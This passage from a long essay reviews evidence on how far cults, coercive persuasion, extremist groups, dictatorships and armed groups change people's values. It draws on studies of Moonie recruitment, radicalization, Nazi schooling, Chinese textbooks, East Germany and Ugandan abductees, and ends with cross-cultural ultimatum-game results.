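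The genetic evidence gives little specific support to the idea that psychopathy is an evolved strategy. Tubbs and colleagues found that genetic influences on psychopathy overlapped with those on substance abuse, poorer health and worse cognitive functioning. This looks more like a collection of mildly harmful variants than an adaptation, though natural selection can favor traits that harm health or happiness if they lead to more surviving children. Miller and Matthew Keller argued in 2006 that many heritable mental disorders persist because so many genes affect the brain that new harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes old ones.

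Mealey's proposal would change the explanation for the failures. A born cheat's brain would have learned exactly what its reward function reinforced, so better learning would only have produced a more skilful cheat. The pass rate would stay the same, because a born cheat is as dangerous to other people as someone whose upbringing failed.

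## Testing how far cults and extremist groups can change adults

Callous people may never have acquired much concern for others, but cults and extremist groups mostly recruit adults who did. These groups therefore test how durable ordinary values are when someone tries to change them. Journalists and worried parents usually hear about the recruits who stayed, but to judge how persuasive a group is, we also need to know how many people it approached, how many came back and how many later left.

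### From a weekend workshop to membership

In the 1970s many British and American parents feared that the Unification Church, founded in South Korea by Sun Myung Moon, had brainwashed their grown-up children. Its members, nicknamed Moonies, invited young people to a weekend workshop, and those who stayed went on to longer courses. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the British branch. According to British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of religious surveys, she collected questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people at workshops and 1,621 applicants.

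She also went to workshops. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, describes hosts who never left a guest alone and constantly paid compliments. In Liverpool someone told her she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Even so, only 10% of people who attended a weekend workshop joined for more than a week, and only 4% were full-time members two years later. Other accounts of her figures put the share who joined at 8%.

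In 1980 the psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a similar study of 104 guests at the church's American workshops. Thirty stayed for the second stage, 18 for the third, and nine joined the church.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of previous stage | Share of all guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, per 1,000 guests** | | | |
| Weekend workshop | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% | 10% |
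| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| **United States** | | | |
| Weekend workshop | 104 | – | 100% |
| One-week course | 30 | 29% | 29% |
| Three-week course | 18 | 60% | 17% |
| Joined | 9 | 50% | 9% |

In both countries about one guest in ten joined, and people who got past the first weekend were much more likely to get past the next stage. Self-selection could produce this pattern even if persuasion never changed anyone's chance of staying. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 guests find communal religious life appealing and have a 90% chance of staying at each stage, while the other 950 have a 6% chance. After one stage, 45 of the keen guests and 57 of the others remain, which is 10% of the total. After the next, about 41 and 3 remain, which is 43% of those who had joined. These figures are close to the British ones.

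A model in which every week of flattery makes everyone more likely to stay would fit just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to randomly admit some applicants to a workshop and turn others away. Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from comparing people who joined with people who did not. Barker found that the guests who seemed most suggestible tended not to join, or left soon afterwards. In Galanter's study, some guests stayed for weeks and liked the group but still went home, and they had closer ties to people outside it than the joiners did. Both findings suggest that a guest's character and circumstances mattered a great deal, though neither rules out persuasion.

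Critics of cults thought 4% was alarmingly high. By their count, only about 1% of the people at one of Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to commit themselves, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone at a workshop had already agreed to give up a weekend. Still, if each weekend had an independent 4% chance of recruiting a person for two years, half of people would join within 17 weekends. Real attempts are not independent, since most people who didn't join after one workshop probably wouldn't join after the next. The British workshops may also have been milder than the church's camp at Boonville in California, which had a reputation for more systematic and effective recruiting.

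About 60% of the people who joined in Britain had left within two years. Some parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their children and argue them out of their beliefs, but most members who left did so without deprogramming.

People can also join the church without ceasing to care about others. A young woman who sells flowers for it fourteen hours a day may care about strangers as much as she ever did, but have new beliefs about what would save them. So the 4% is better seen as an upper limit on the share of guests who lost their concern for others than as an estimate of that share.

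### Coercive persuasion

The idea of brainwashing came from prisons and camps, which people could not leave. The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word in English in 1950, in reports on Communist China. Scholars preferred the terms "thought reform" and "coercive persuasion". *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article, uses both terms for programmes that can substantially change behaviour and attitudes through coercion, persuasion and group pressure.

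The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through thought reform in China. His 1961 book describes how the authorities controlled everything people heard and demanded constant confession. They taught a doctrine that nobody could question, and expected people to trust it over their own experience. Most of the Westerners rejected the doctrine after their release, though some remained confused for a long time.

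Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed American prisoners returning from the Korean War, divided the process of changing a prisoner's beliefs into three stages. Captors first "unfreeze" a prisoner by removing whatever supports his old beliefs, for example by separating him from his officers and withholding encouraging letters from home. They then offer him a new way of seeing himself, often through cellmates who have already accepted it. Finally, they "refreeze" the change by surrounding him with people who approve of it. Each step could be small. A prisoner might agree to write that the United States was not perfect, then to list its faults, and then to read the list aloud to other prisoners.

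When the war ended, 21 American prisoners refused to go home and about 4,400 returned, so roughly 0.5% refused. Refusal is an imperfect measure of changed values, because some of the 21 may have stayed for fear of being punished for collaborating, and some of the men who went home may have changed their opinions without wanting to live in China. But captors who controlled these men's food, company and news for months or years persuaded very few of them to give up their country.

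### The dispute over brainwashing

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied returning prisoners of war, argued that cults could get comparable results without imprisoning people. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) made this case to the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques*. The report covered religious cults, psychotherapy cults and commercial self-improvement courses, and focused on organised deception rather than individual swindlers. The association declined to endorse it in 1987, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

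Barker accepted that brainwashing might explain some religious conversions, but thought it explained hardly any membership of the Unification Church. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, looked at why accusations of brainwashing were so popular. Close-knit groups act as substitute families, which upsets the real ones, and they attract young people who might otherwise have joined ordinary churches. This is a plausible account of why people were eager to believe in mind control, but the accusations could still be true.

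The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the idea, in which brainwashing mainly helps groups keep members rather than recruit them. On his account, committed members come to depend on the group so completely that leaving feels unbearable, even when they are free to go. If so, the many guests who never joined don't count against his view. The 60 in 100 recruits who left within two years are stronger evidence against it, though he could reply that they left before they had become dependent enough.

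Few people on either side of the debate doubt that groups isolate recruits, ration approval and ask for slightly more commitment each time. After a week at a Unification Church workshop in Barrytown, New York, one student tried to leave and waited for a taxi that the hosts had promised to call but never did. When the student called one, the student's backpack went missing, and it turned up only after the student threatened to sue. These methods work through ordinary learning from rewards, not a special psychological force, in a place where one group provides nearly all the rewards and makes it awkward to look for others. The two sides still disagree about whether such conditions can overwhelm a normal adult's ability to choose, and the recruitment figures suggest that they rarely do.

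### Radical opinions and radical acts

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko think supporting violence and committing it should be pictured as parts of two separate pyramids, not as steps on one ladder. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about the cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think violence for it is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to act. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists.

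Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and the two places can differ. A student may think bombings are justified but never act on that view, while a petty criminal may drive for a cousin's cell without caring much about its aims. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever commit radical violence.

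They also combined 127 studies from democratic countries to find out which kinds of people hold such views, intend to act on them, or do act. The table gives some of their correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A dash means they gave no combined figure, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions | Radical behaviour |
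|---|---|---|---|
| More education | −0.07 | −0.03* | −0.04* |
| Psychopathy | 0.19* | – | – |
| Feeling personally deprived | 0.11 | 0.14* | – |
| Feeling that one's group is deprived | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Friends who break rules or hold radical views | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

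Poverty and lack of education, two popular explanations for radicalization, hardly matter. Identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group, had the strongest correlation with radical intentions, at 0.52, but this figure comes from only three samples with 650 people in total. Even a correlation this strong accounts for only about 27% of the differences in intentions (0.52 squared).

Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether, for example, someone joined a militant group because they felt fused with it or came to feel fused after years of shared danger. The figures for behaviour come from just 12 studies, some of which compared terrorists with the general public and others with non-violent radicals.

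The estimate for psychopathy is too uncertain to show whether callous people are drawn to extremism. It comes from two samples, and its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.47. A broader measure that combines psychopathy with narcissism and a manipulative outlook correlated at 0.20 with radical intentions. Callousness may therefore contribute somewhat, but loyalty to a group contributes much more, according to the same review.

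Mental illness doesn't explain much either. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, pooled studies of terrorists and estimated that 17.4% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives. The comparable figure for people worldwide is 29.2%. The true rate among terrorists is probably higher than 17.4%, because many of the studies relied on news and court reports, which can miss a diagnosis. The rate of any mental health difficulty was 21.2% in studies based on public sources and 39.1% in those that used interviews or confidential files. It was higher among lone attackers (36.1%) than among other terrorists (20.5%).

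The difference could arise because organised groups turn away unstable recruits, or because isolated people lack friends who might calm them down. Sarma and colleagues rated nearly all of the studies as having a high risk of bias, so the safest conclusion is that most members of terrorist groups are not obviously mentally ill. Members without a diagnosis could still be callous.

### Values that people refuse to sell

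Researchers call a value sacred if people refuse to give it up for any material benefit. A farmer who would sell his other fields might refuse any price for the one where his parents are buried. Scott Atran, an anthropologist who has interviewed fighters in several wars, thinks such values help explain why people fight on when they are likely to lose.

In 2007 Atran, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues tested this idea with Israeli settlers and Palestinians. They described possible peace deals in which each side gave up something important, such as land or refugees' right to return. Some versions added money or other material benefits, which made people who regarded the issue as sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. Their opposition softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarises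 Atran's explanation. When a belief marks who belongs to a group and the group feels threatened, its members take an offer to negotiate as an attack and state the belief more strongly.

Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, studied whether rejection makes people hold their values more strongly. They surveyed 535 young men of Moroccan origin in and around Barcelona, and half expressed some willingness to take part in or support violence for values that jihadist groups promote. Of these, 38 agreed to a brain scan. They rated their willingness to fight and die for different values on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 4.7 for values they held sacred and 3.3 for others.

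The men then played a two-minute online ball game with three supposed players who had Spanish names. Half of the men received the ball only twice in 30 throws, while the rest got it a third of the time. Afterwards the excluded men were more willing to fight for values they had not held sacred. Their answers about sacred values did not change in the same way.

The results do not show that the ball game radicalised anyone. The excluded men did not treat significantly more of their values as sacred afterwards. They may have said they were readier to fight simply because they were angry when they answered. The experiment is better evidence that rejection can raise people's stated readiness to fight than that it changes what they value.

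A related experiment tried to lower that readiness. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, recruited 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Their willingness to fight and die for sacred values averaged 6.6 out of 7. The researchers then showed each man an invented figure and told him it was the average answer of Pakistanis in the city. For some values, they set this figure two points below his own answer. The men were outraged, but when they answered again they had moved towards the invented average, for sacred values as much as for others.

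Six months later the researchers reached 18 of the men, who still held nearly all the same values sacred. So the men's willingness to fight for a value was easier to shift than the value itself, at least for an hour in a laboratory. The researchers did not track what the men did later, and some may have changed their answers only to avoid looking odd.

The brain scans add little. Hamid and colleagues found less activity for sacred values in regions associated with weighing costs and benefits, including the inferior frontal gyrus, near the front of the brain. Pretus and colleagues found more activity in the left part of that gyrus. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, wrongly says both studies found less activity. It rightly warns that both chose participants for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to other people's sacred values.

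### Leaving extremist groups

Researchers who study how people leave extremist groups distinguish disengagement, which means giving up violence, from deradicalization, which means giving up the beliefs behind it. Former militants often give up violence but keep the beliefs, much as Hamid's participants became less willing to fight without giving up their values. *Dedicated to the Cause* lists reasons for leaving, including prison, exhaustion, family changes, fear of being caught and disappointment with the group. Some militants decide that violence is not working.

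The best-known attempt to change militants' beliefs was in Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state until the army destroyed them in 2009. The government then detained thousands of surviving members for what it called rehabilitation. According to a summary by the McCain Institute, the programme offered schooling, job training, and psychological and social support. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber et al., 2018) assessed the programme.

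Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that detainees answered five questions about support for violent extremism and 11 about shame, humiliation and feeling insignificant, at the start and end of a year. Over that year, extremism scores fell further among detainees in the full programme than among those who received minimal treatment. Detainees who felt less insignificant tended to be less extreme, while those with ties to other former fighters tended to be more extreme. After release, former members expressed less extreme views than other Tamils in the community.

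Webber's team drew on a theory that Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues proposed in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*. According to this theory, people turn to extremism largely because they want to matter, so a job or a skill that earns respect should reduce the attraction. The theory fits the Sri Lankan results, but other evidence for it is weaker. In the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, the desire for significance correlated at only 0.14 with radical attitudes and 0.11 with radical intentions.

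We also have good reason to doubt the detainees' answers, because they were in the custody of the army that had defeated them and could guess which opinions would get them home sooner. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, published by the Tamil advocacy group Ilankai Tamil Sangam, calls the scheme an instrument of brutality and repression. If that is even partly true, fear could explain why people who had been through it sounded more moderate than their neighbours.

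The Tigers' defeat may explain much of the change in their former members. In its review of prison programmes, XCEPT (2022) considers the evidence from Sri Lanka good, but notes that the programme followed the Tigers' total military defeat and might not succeed elsewhere. ICSVE, a centre that studies violent extremism, observes that many terrorist groups were already fading when efforts to reform their members took place. XCEPT found no study that met its preferred standard of interviews with large numbers of participants and at least five years of follow-up.

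### Whether recruits stop caring or care about fewer people

A recruit who plants a bomb might have stopped caring about other people, or might still care but only about his own side. The evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Radical intentions correlate far more strongly with a sense that one's group is deprived than with a sense that one is deprived oneself, and a man who cared about nobody would have little reason to resent an injury to strangers who share his religion. Identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, correlates even more strongly with radical intentions. Someone willing to die for a group may also want glory or its members' approval, but indifference to everyone is a poor explanation of such a sacrifice.

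People who leave these groups also provide some evidence that joining doesn't usually destroy concern for others. Militants who leave because of changes in their families must have still cared about those families, or come to care about them, while they belonged to the group. Most former cult members seem to return to ordinary lives, whereas we would expect them to stay callous if joining had destroyed their concern for others. However, researchers have more often asked former members what they believe than whom they care about.

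This explanation does not fit every recruit. The links with criminal records and imprisonment suggest that some violent extremists cared little about harming others before they adopted an ideology. The ideology may have given them a target or an excuse. Such people may be common, but they are poor evidence that a group can corrupt someone with sound values.

Whether a bomber loves his comrades matters for judging how durable human values are, even though it makes no difference to his victims. Adults seem to keep their ability to care about others under pressure that would be hard to intensify, but the range of people they care about is easier to change. How much easier is unclear, because researchers have not measured how the same people respond to outsiders' suffering before, during and after membership in a group.

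## Testing how far schools, states and armed groups can shape the young

If anyone's values are easy to shape, children's should be. A six-year-old in a dictatorship has much less basis for doubting what they are taught than an adult cult recruit, who already has friends, habits and opinions from an earlier life. The state may also run the youth club and the radio station.

### Growing up under Nazism

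Teachers in Nazi Germany taught racial hatred in every subject, not just biology. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose teaching handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. In these surveys, about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7.

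Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions. These asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else. The gap shrank to 3.9 points but remained significant when the comparison included only people born before 1950.

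Germans born in the 1920s spent more of their school years under the Nazis than other Germans did, yet the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical men died in the war because they volunteered for Waffen-SS units with very high casualties. Two findings support this. Women born in the 1920s were more likely to be committed antisemites, and in places with a record of antisemitic violence, fewer men of that age survived to take part in the survey.

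The effect also depended on what people in a town had believed before the Nazis. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties campaigned for parliament on an exclusively anti-Jewish platform. If v is the percentage of the local vote they won on average, Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that a childhood under Nazism raised the share of committed antisemites by about

4.3 + 0.4v percentage points.

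The increase was therefore 4.3 points in a town where these parties had won no votes, and 8.3 points where they had won 10%. Voigtländer and Voth emphasise that the increase was larger where the parties had more support, and conclude that indoctrination works best when it confirms existing prejudice. But the 4.3-point increase also matters, since it means that the regime produced some committed antisemites even where these parties had no following.

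It is harder to say which part of a Nazi childhood was responsible. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members per person varied between towns, but none of these predicted how much more antisemitic the local children became. Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations accounted for most of the increase. They had no unschooled group for comparison, because nearly all German children attended both. The youngest people in the 1930s group were six when the war ended, so some of what they learned must have come from home or the street.

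These attitudes lasted half a century, although the country, at least in the West, soon began to teach the opposite. But about nine in ten people who grew up under Nazism were not committed antisemites when surveyed. The surveys cannot show how many of them held such views in 1945 and later changed their minds.

### New textbooks in China

A reform of Chinese high schools allows a cleaner test of teaching itself. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new politics textbooks openly intended to shape students' beliefs. Provinces adopted them in different years, and only for students just starting high school. In *Curriculum and ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had used the old books and some the new.

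Their method compares changes between provinces. Suppose that trust in officials rises by 5 points from one year's students to the next in a province that keeps the old books, and by 12 points in a province that switches. A 5-point rise would probably have happened in the second province anyway, so they attribute only the other 7 points to the new books.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, all as the government wanted. The effect on trust in local officials was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, that the new books affected students' views on democracy more than twice as much as having parents in the Communist Party did.

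Other lessons failed. The government wanted students to see the country's ethnic groups as one people, but the change in their views was too small to be statistically significant. It also wanted them to care more about the environment, but they became slightly less willing to protect it. Students with the new books invested less in stocks and bonds, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have cooperated with ethnic minorities.

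Cantoni and colleagues summarise the results as persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who came to hold a view because of the teaching, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%. If 40 students in a class of 100 would have trusted officials anyway, a rate of 8% means that the teaching would persuade about five of the other 60. More than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%.

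These figures may be too high for China as a whole because Peking University students are unusually good at absorbing textbooks, or too low because they have a reputation for being critical of the government. The study also measures only the effect of replacing one set of official textbooks with another. Both groups had already spent years in schools run by the same party, so the total effect of that schooling could be much larger.

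### East Germans after reunification

From 1949 to 1990, East Germans lived in a communist state and West Germans in a capitalist one, a division neither population had chosen. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used this history in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* to study how a political system changes what people want. In a large survey in 1997 and 2002, Germans said who should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. East Germans were more likely to name the state, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and employment. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

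The gap narrowed from the first survey to the second. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years if it kept narrowing at the same rate. About two thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their views, and the rest from young people replacing the old.

The gap later closed more slowly. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question, and these gaps shrank by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, only the gap on unemployment had narrowed significantly further, and individuals had, on average, stopped converging. At the new pace, East and West Germans would take about another century to agree about support for the sick. Even people born after reunification were more likely to favour the state if their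 parents came from the East.

Opinions on other subjects have converged faster. Gallup reports that the average gap between East and West across 53 measures of public opinion fell from 4.9 points in 2008–2010 to 2.2 points in a later survey.

The slowdown also weakens a defence of the original study. About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that if these departures explained the whole difference, the people who stayed would not have changed their views after 1990. Their views did change at first, so the departures can't explain the whole difference, but they may explain some of the gap that remains.

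Germany's division shows how long an upbringing can affect political values after the system behind it has collapsed. Wanting a generous welfare state is not a moral failing, though, and should not be equated with antisemitism.

### Abducted children in Uganda

Armed groups put children under far harsher pressure than schools do. From the late 1980s, the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted tens of thousands of young people in northern Uganda. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan surveyed more than 700 young men and boys from the area, including many former abductees, and published the main results in 2010. The rebels raided homes at night and took almost any adolescent boy they found. Since they did not choose boys for being cruel or rebellious, differences between abductees and their neighbours are probably due to what happened after they were taken.

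In 2013, Bernd Beber and Blattman argued that because children generally fight less well than adults, they are worth taking only if they are easier to frighten, indoctrinate and deceive. The former recruits' accounts supported this. The rebels beat or killed people who tried to escape. Kony claimed that spirits guided him, and commanders told recruits that the army or their neighbours would kill them if they went home. The rebels also forced some children to attack civilians or even relatives, which made the warning about the neighbours easier to believe.

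Some recruits came to feel loyal to Kony, but most of the abductees in the survey had escaped. They had lost nearly a year of schooling on average, were half as likely as their peers to have skilled work, and earned about a third less. Serious psychological distress was concentrated among those who had experienced the worst violence. Blattman and Annan found little sign that former abductees were more aggressive than other young men, and most had gone back to their families. In a separate 2009 paper, Blattman reported that former abductees were more likely to vote and to become community leaders.

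The researchers could not interview abductees who had died or were still with the rebels, so their sample may have left out the most loyal. Voting and living peacefully at home also don't prove that someone's concern for others is intact. Still, if terror and forced killing usually destroyed a child's values, these young men should have been much more dangerous than their neighbours.

### Policemen who could refuse

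Unlike the Ugandan children, the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were not threatened with death if they refused to kill. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what this unit of nearly 500 German policemen did in occupied Poland, mainly from statements that prosecutors took in the 1960s. Most were middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, in a city that Browning considered one of the least Nazi in Germany.

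One morning in July 1942, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the town of Józefów. Visibly upset, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. By the end of the day, the others had murdered around 1,500 people. Some men asked to stop once the shooting had begun, and others hid or worked slowly. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

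Many of the men were distressed after Józefów, drank heavily that night and did not want to talk about it. Their reactions suggest that they could still feel empathy but that other motives outweighed it. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Several who refused said they were too weak to do it, which avoided any moral criticism of the others. Later massacres were easier for the men, partly from habit and partly because their superiors gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries from elsewhere. Fear of punishment explains little, since defence lawyers in decades of trials never produced a case in which a German suffered severely for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

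Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied the same unit and argued in 1996 that the men killed willingly because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany. The testimony can't fully settle this, because men under investigation for murder had good reason to stress pressure from their comrades and say little about hatred. Whichever explanation is right, propaganda did not determine what each man would do, since the men who declined had lived under it too.

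Byrnes attributes much of human decency to the wish for approval. If Browning is right, the same wish helped to keep men shooting at Józefów. It makes people behave well only when the people whose approval they want expect good behaviour.

### Holding back empathy from the other side

One policeman at Józefów shot his first victims and then talked to the next two, a mother and daughter. When he learned that they were Germans from Kassel, he refused to continue. His empathy seems to have depended on whether he saw the victims as his own people.

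A brain-imaging experiment suggests how this might happen. In a study published in 2016, Jonathan Levy, Ruth Feldman and colleagues measured how the brains of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents responded to seeing people from both sides in pain. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields closely enough to separate an immediate response from one a fraction of a second later. At first the adolescents' brains responded to pain on either side. The response to the other side's pain then weakened, while the response to their own side's grew stronger. The AI researcher Beren Millidge discusses these results in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*.

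Millidge argues that the adolescents must have learned to hold back their empathy, because evolution could not have specified in advance who their enemies would be. This shows that they had to learn whom to exclude, but they may not have had to learn how, since an inborn mechanism could reduce empathy for anyone a child comes to regard as an enemy. All the participants had grown up with the conflict, so the study can't show whether children elsewhere respond differently. A weaker brain response also doesn't necessarily make someone more willing to cause harm.

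### Do killers have to see their victims as less than human?

Millidge repeats the common view that killers in a genocide need a long period of dehumanization to suppress their empathy. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin, and Hutu extremists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. Zhou and Hare (2022), in *The Early Expression of Blatant Dehumanization in Children*, cite research in which people who rated a group as less human were more willing to accept harm to it, even after researchers controlled for dislike of the group.

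Zhou and Hare also tested children at a summer camp at the Atlanta zoo. The children belonged to teams named after likeable animals, and an experimenter told them about a rival "Slug group" that was impolite, selfish and sloppy. The children then rated both groups on picture scales, one of which ran from a doll's face to a human face. They tended to rate the Slugs as less human than their own team, and those who did were more willing to punish Slugs who misbehaved. Zhou and Hare conclude that dehumanization does not require years of exposure to adult prejudice.

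However, the experimenter had given the rivals both an animal's name and a bad character. A child who picked the doll's face might have meant only that the Slugs were nasty. The link with punishment is also ambiguous, because a child may want to punish a selfish group without doubting that its members are human.

Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, addressed this problem in adults. Earlier researchers had found that people attribute emotions that seem uniquely human, such as hope and remorse, more to their own group than to others. Because people did this even for unpleasant emotions such as guilt, those researchers thought favouritism alone could not explain it. Enock and colleagues pointed out that guilt, though unpleasant to feel, reflects well on someone who has done wrong, so attributing it to your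 own group may still be a compliment.

In 13 experiments, 1,690 people judged groups including Muslims, criminals and opponents of vaccination. When the list of emotions included antisocial ones, participants attributed antisocial emotions more to the other group and kind emotions more to their own. They did not deny other groups uniquely human emotions in general. The same pattern appeared in a final experiment with arbitrary groups that had no history of conflict.

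These results are strong evidence against one theory of subtle dehumanization, but they don't show what goes on in the mind of someone who calls people vermin and then kills them. For such cases, Enock and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom. Nazi propaganda also called Jews treacherous and corrupt, accusations that make sense only against humans. Someone who believes a group is plotting against his family may want to kill its members because he attributes human intentions to them.

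Group preference explains more of this evidence with fewer assumptions. It fits the policeman's response to the women from Kassel, and it doesn't require killers to hold two contradictory beliefs about their victims. Comparisons with animals may still make killing easier once hatred exists. But if group preference and hostility are the main causes of the killing, teaching people that their enemies are human will not be enough to protect those enemies.

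### Pressure that starts early and pressure that starts late

Attitudes learned in childhood have lasted longer than most adult conversions. Most British recruits to the Unification Church soon left, and most Westerners put through Chinese thought reform rejected it once they were free. By contrast, Nazi teaching still had a measurable effect after 50 years, as did life in East Germany after 27 years.

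Age is only one possible reason. A church recruit who loses faith can go back to parents and friends who never shared it, but a child in Nazi Germany or East Germany lived among people who had heard the same message, and stayed among them after the regime fell. The East German effect was strongest in those who had spent the most years under communism, many of them as adults, so length of exposure also seems to matter. The Ugandan abductees were young, but the rebels held most of them for months rather than a whole childhood, and their families wanted them back. Their recovery suggests that having a community to return to can matter more than how brutal the pressure was.

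The comparison is also uneven, because researchers counted how many adults left a group but measured what former schoolchildren believed. Someone can leave a church and still believe much of its doctrine. A gap of six percentage points in committed antisemitism is a large effect half a century after the regime ended, but it is far from total control.

The antisemitism that children learned in the 1930s lasted, so durable values are an advantage only if they are good. The German and Chinese studies also suggest that a lesson's effect depends on its social and political context, which matters to anyone designing a training environment. Nazi teaching worked best where neighbours already agreed with it. The Chinese textbooks changed students' trust in officials but did not make them care more about the environment, perhaps because the government was also promoting economic growth.

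## Measuring how much moral values differ between cultures

Most people learn their values from families and neighbours, not from a dictatorship or a rebel army, but what they are taught still varies from place to place. If people end up with similar values anyway, the way humans acquire values does well on convergence. Surveys can test this, but people may give the answers their society expects, so researchers have also observed what people do with money, lost property and requests for help.

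### Dividing money in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player some money, say $100, and that player offers part of it to a second. Neither knows who the other is. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, and the first knew this about the second, the first would offer no more than $1 and the second would accept it. University students offer $40 to $45 on average, and refuse offers of $20 about half the time.

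Students are much more alike than people in general, so in the late 1990s a team of anthropologists and economists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes worth at least a day's wages. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported average offers from 26% to 58%. The table gives slightly revised figures for eight of these societies, taken from the fuller account, *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). It omits refusals in Lamalera, where the experimenter made up the offers that the second players saw.

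| Society | Main livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | – |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | Slash-and-burn farming | 43% | 2 of 15 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
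| Machiguenga, Peru | Slash-and-burn farming | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Slash-and-burn farming | 25% | 0 of 14 |

In no society did people commonly make the smallest possible offer. A player's age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict how much they offered, but two features of their society did. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people's livelihood depended on cooperating with others outside the immediate family (C). They also built an index of how far people lived by buying and selling, in large settlements with complex politics (M). The best fit was roughly

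average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1C + 1.2M

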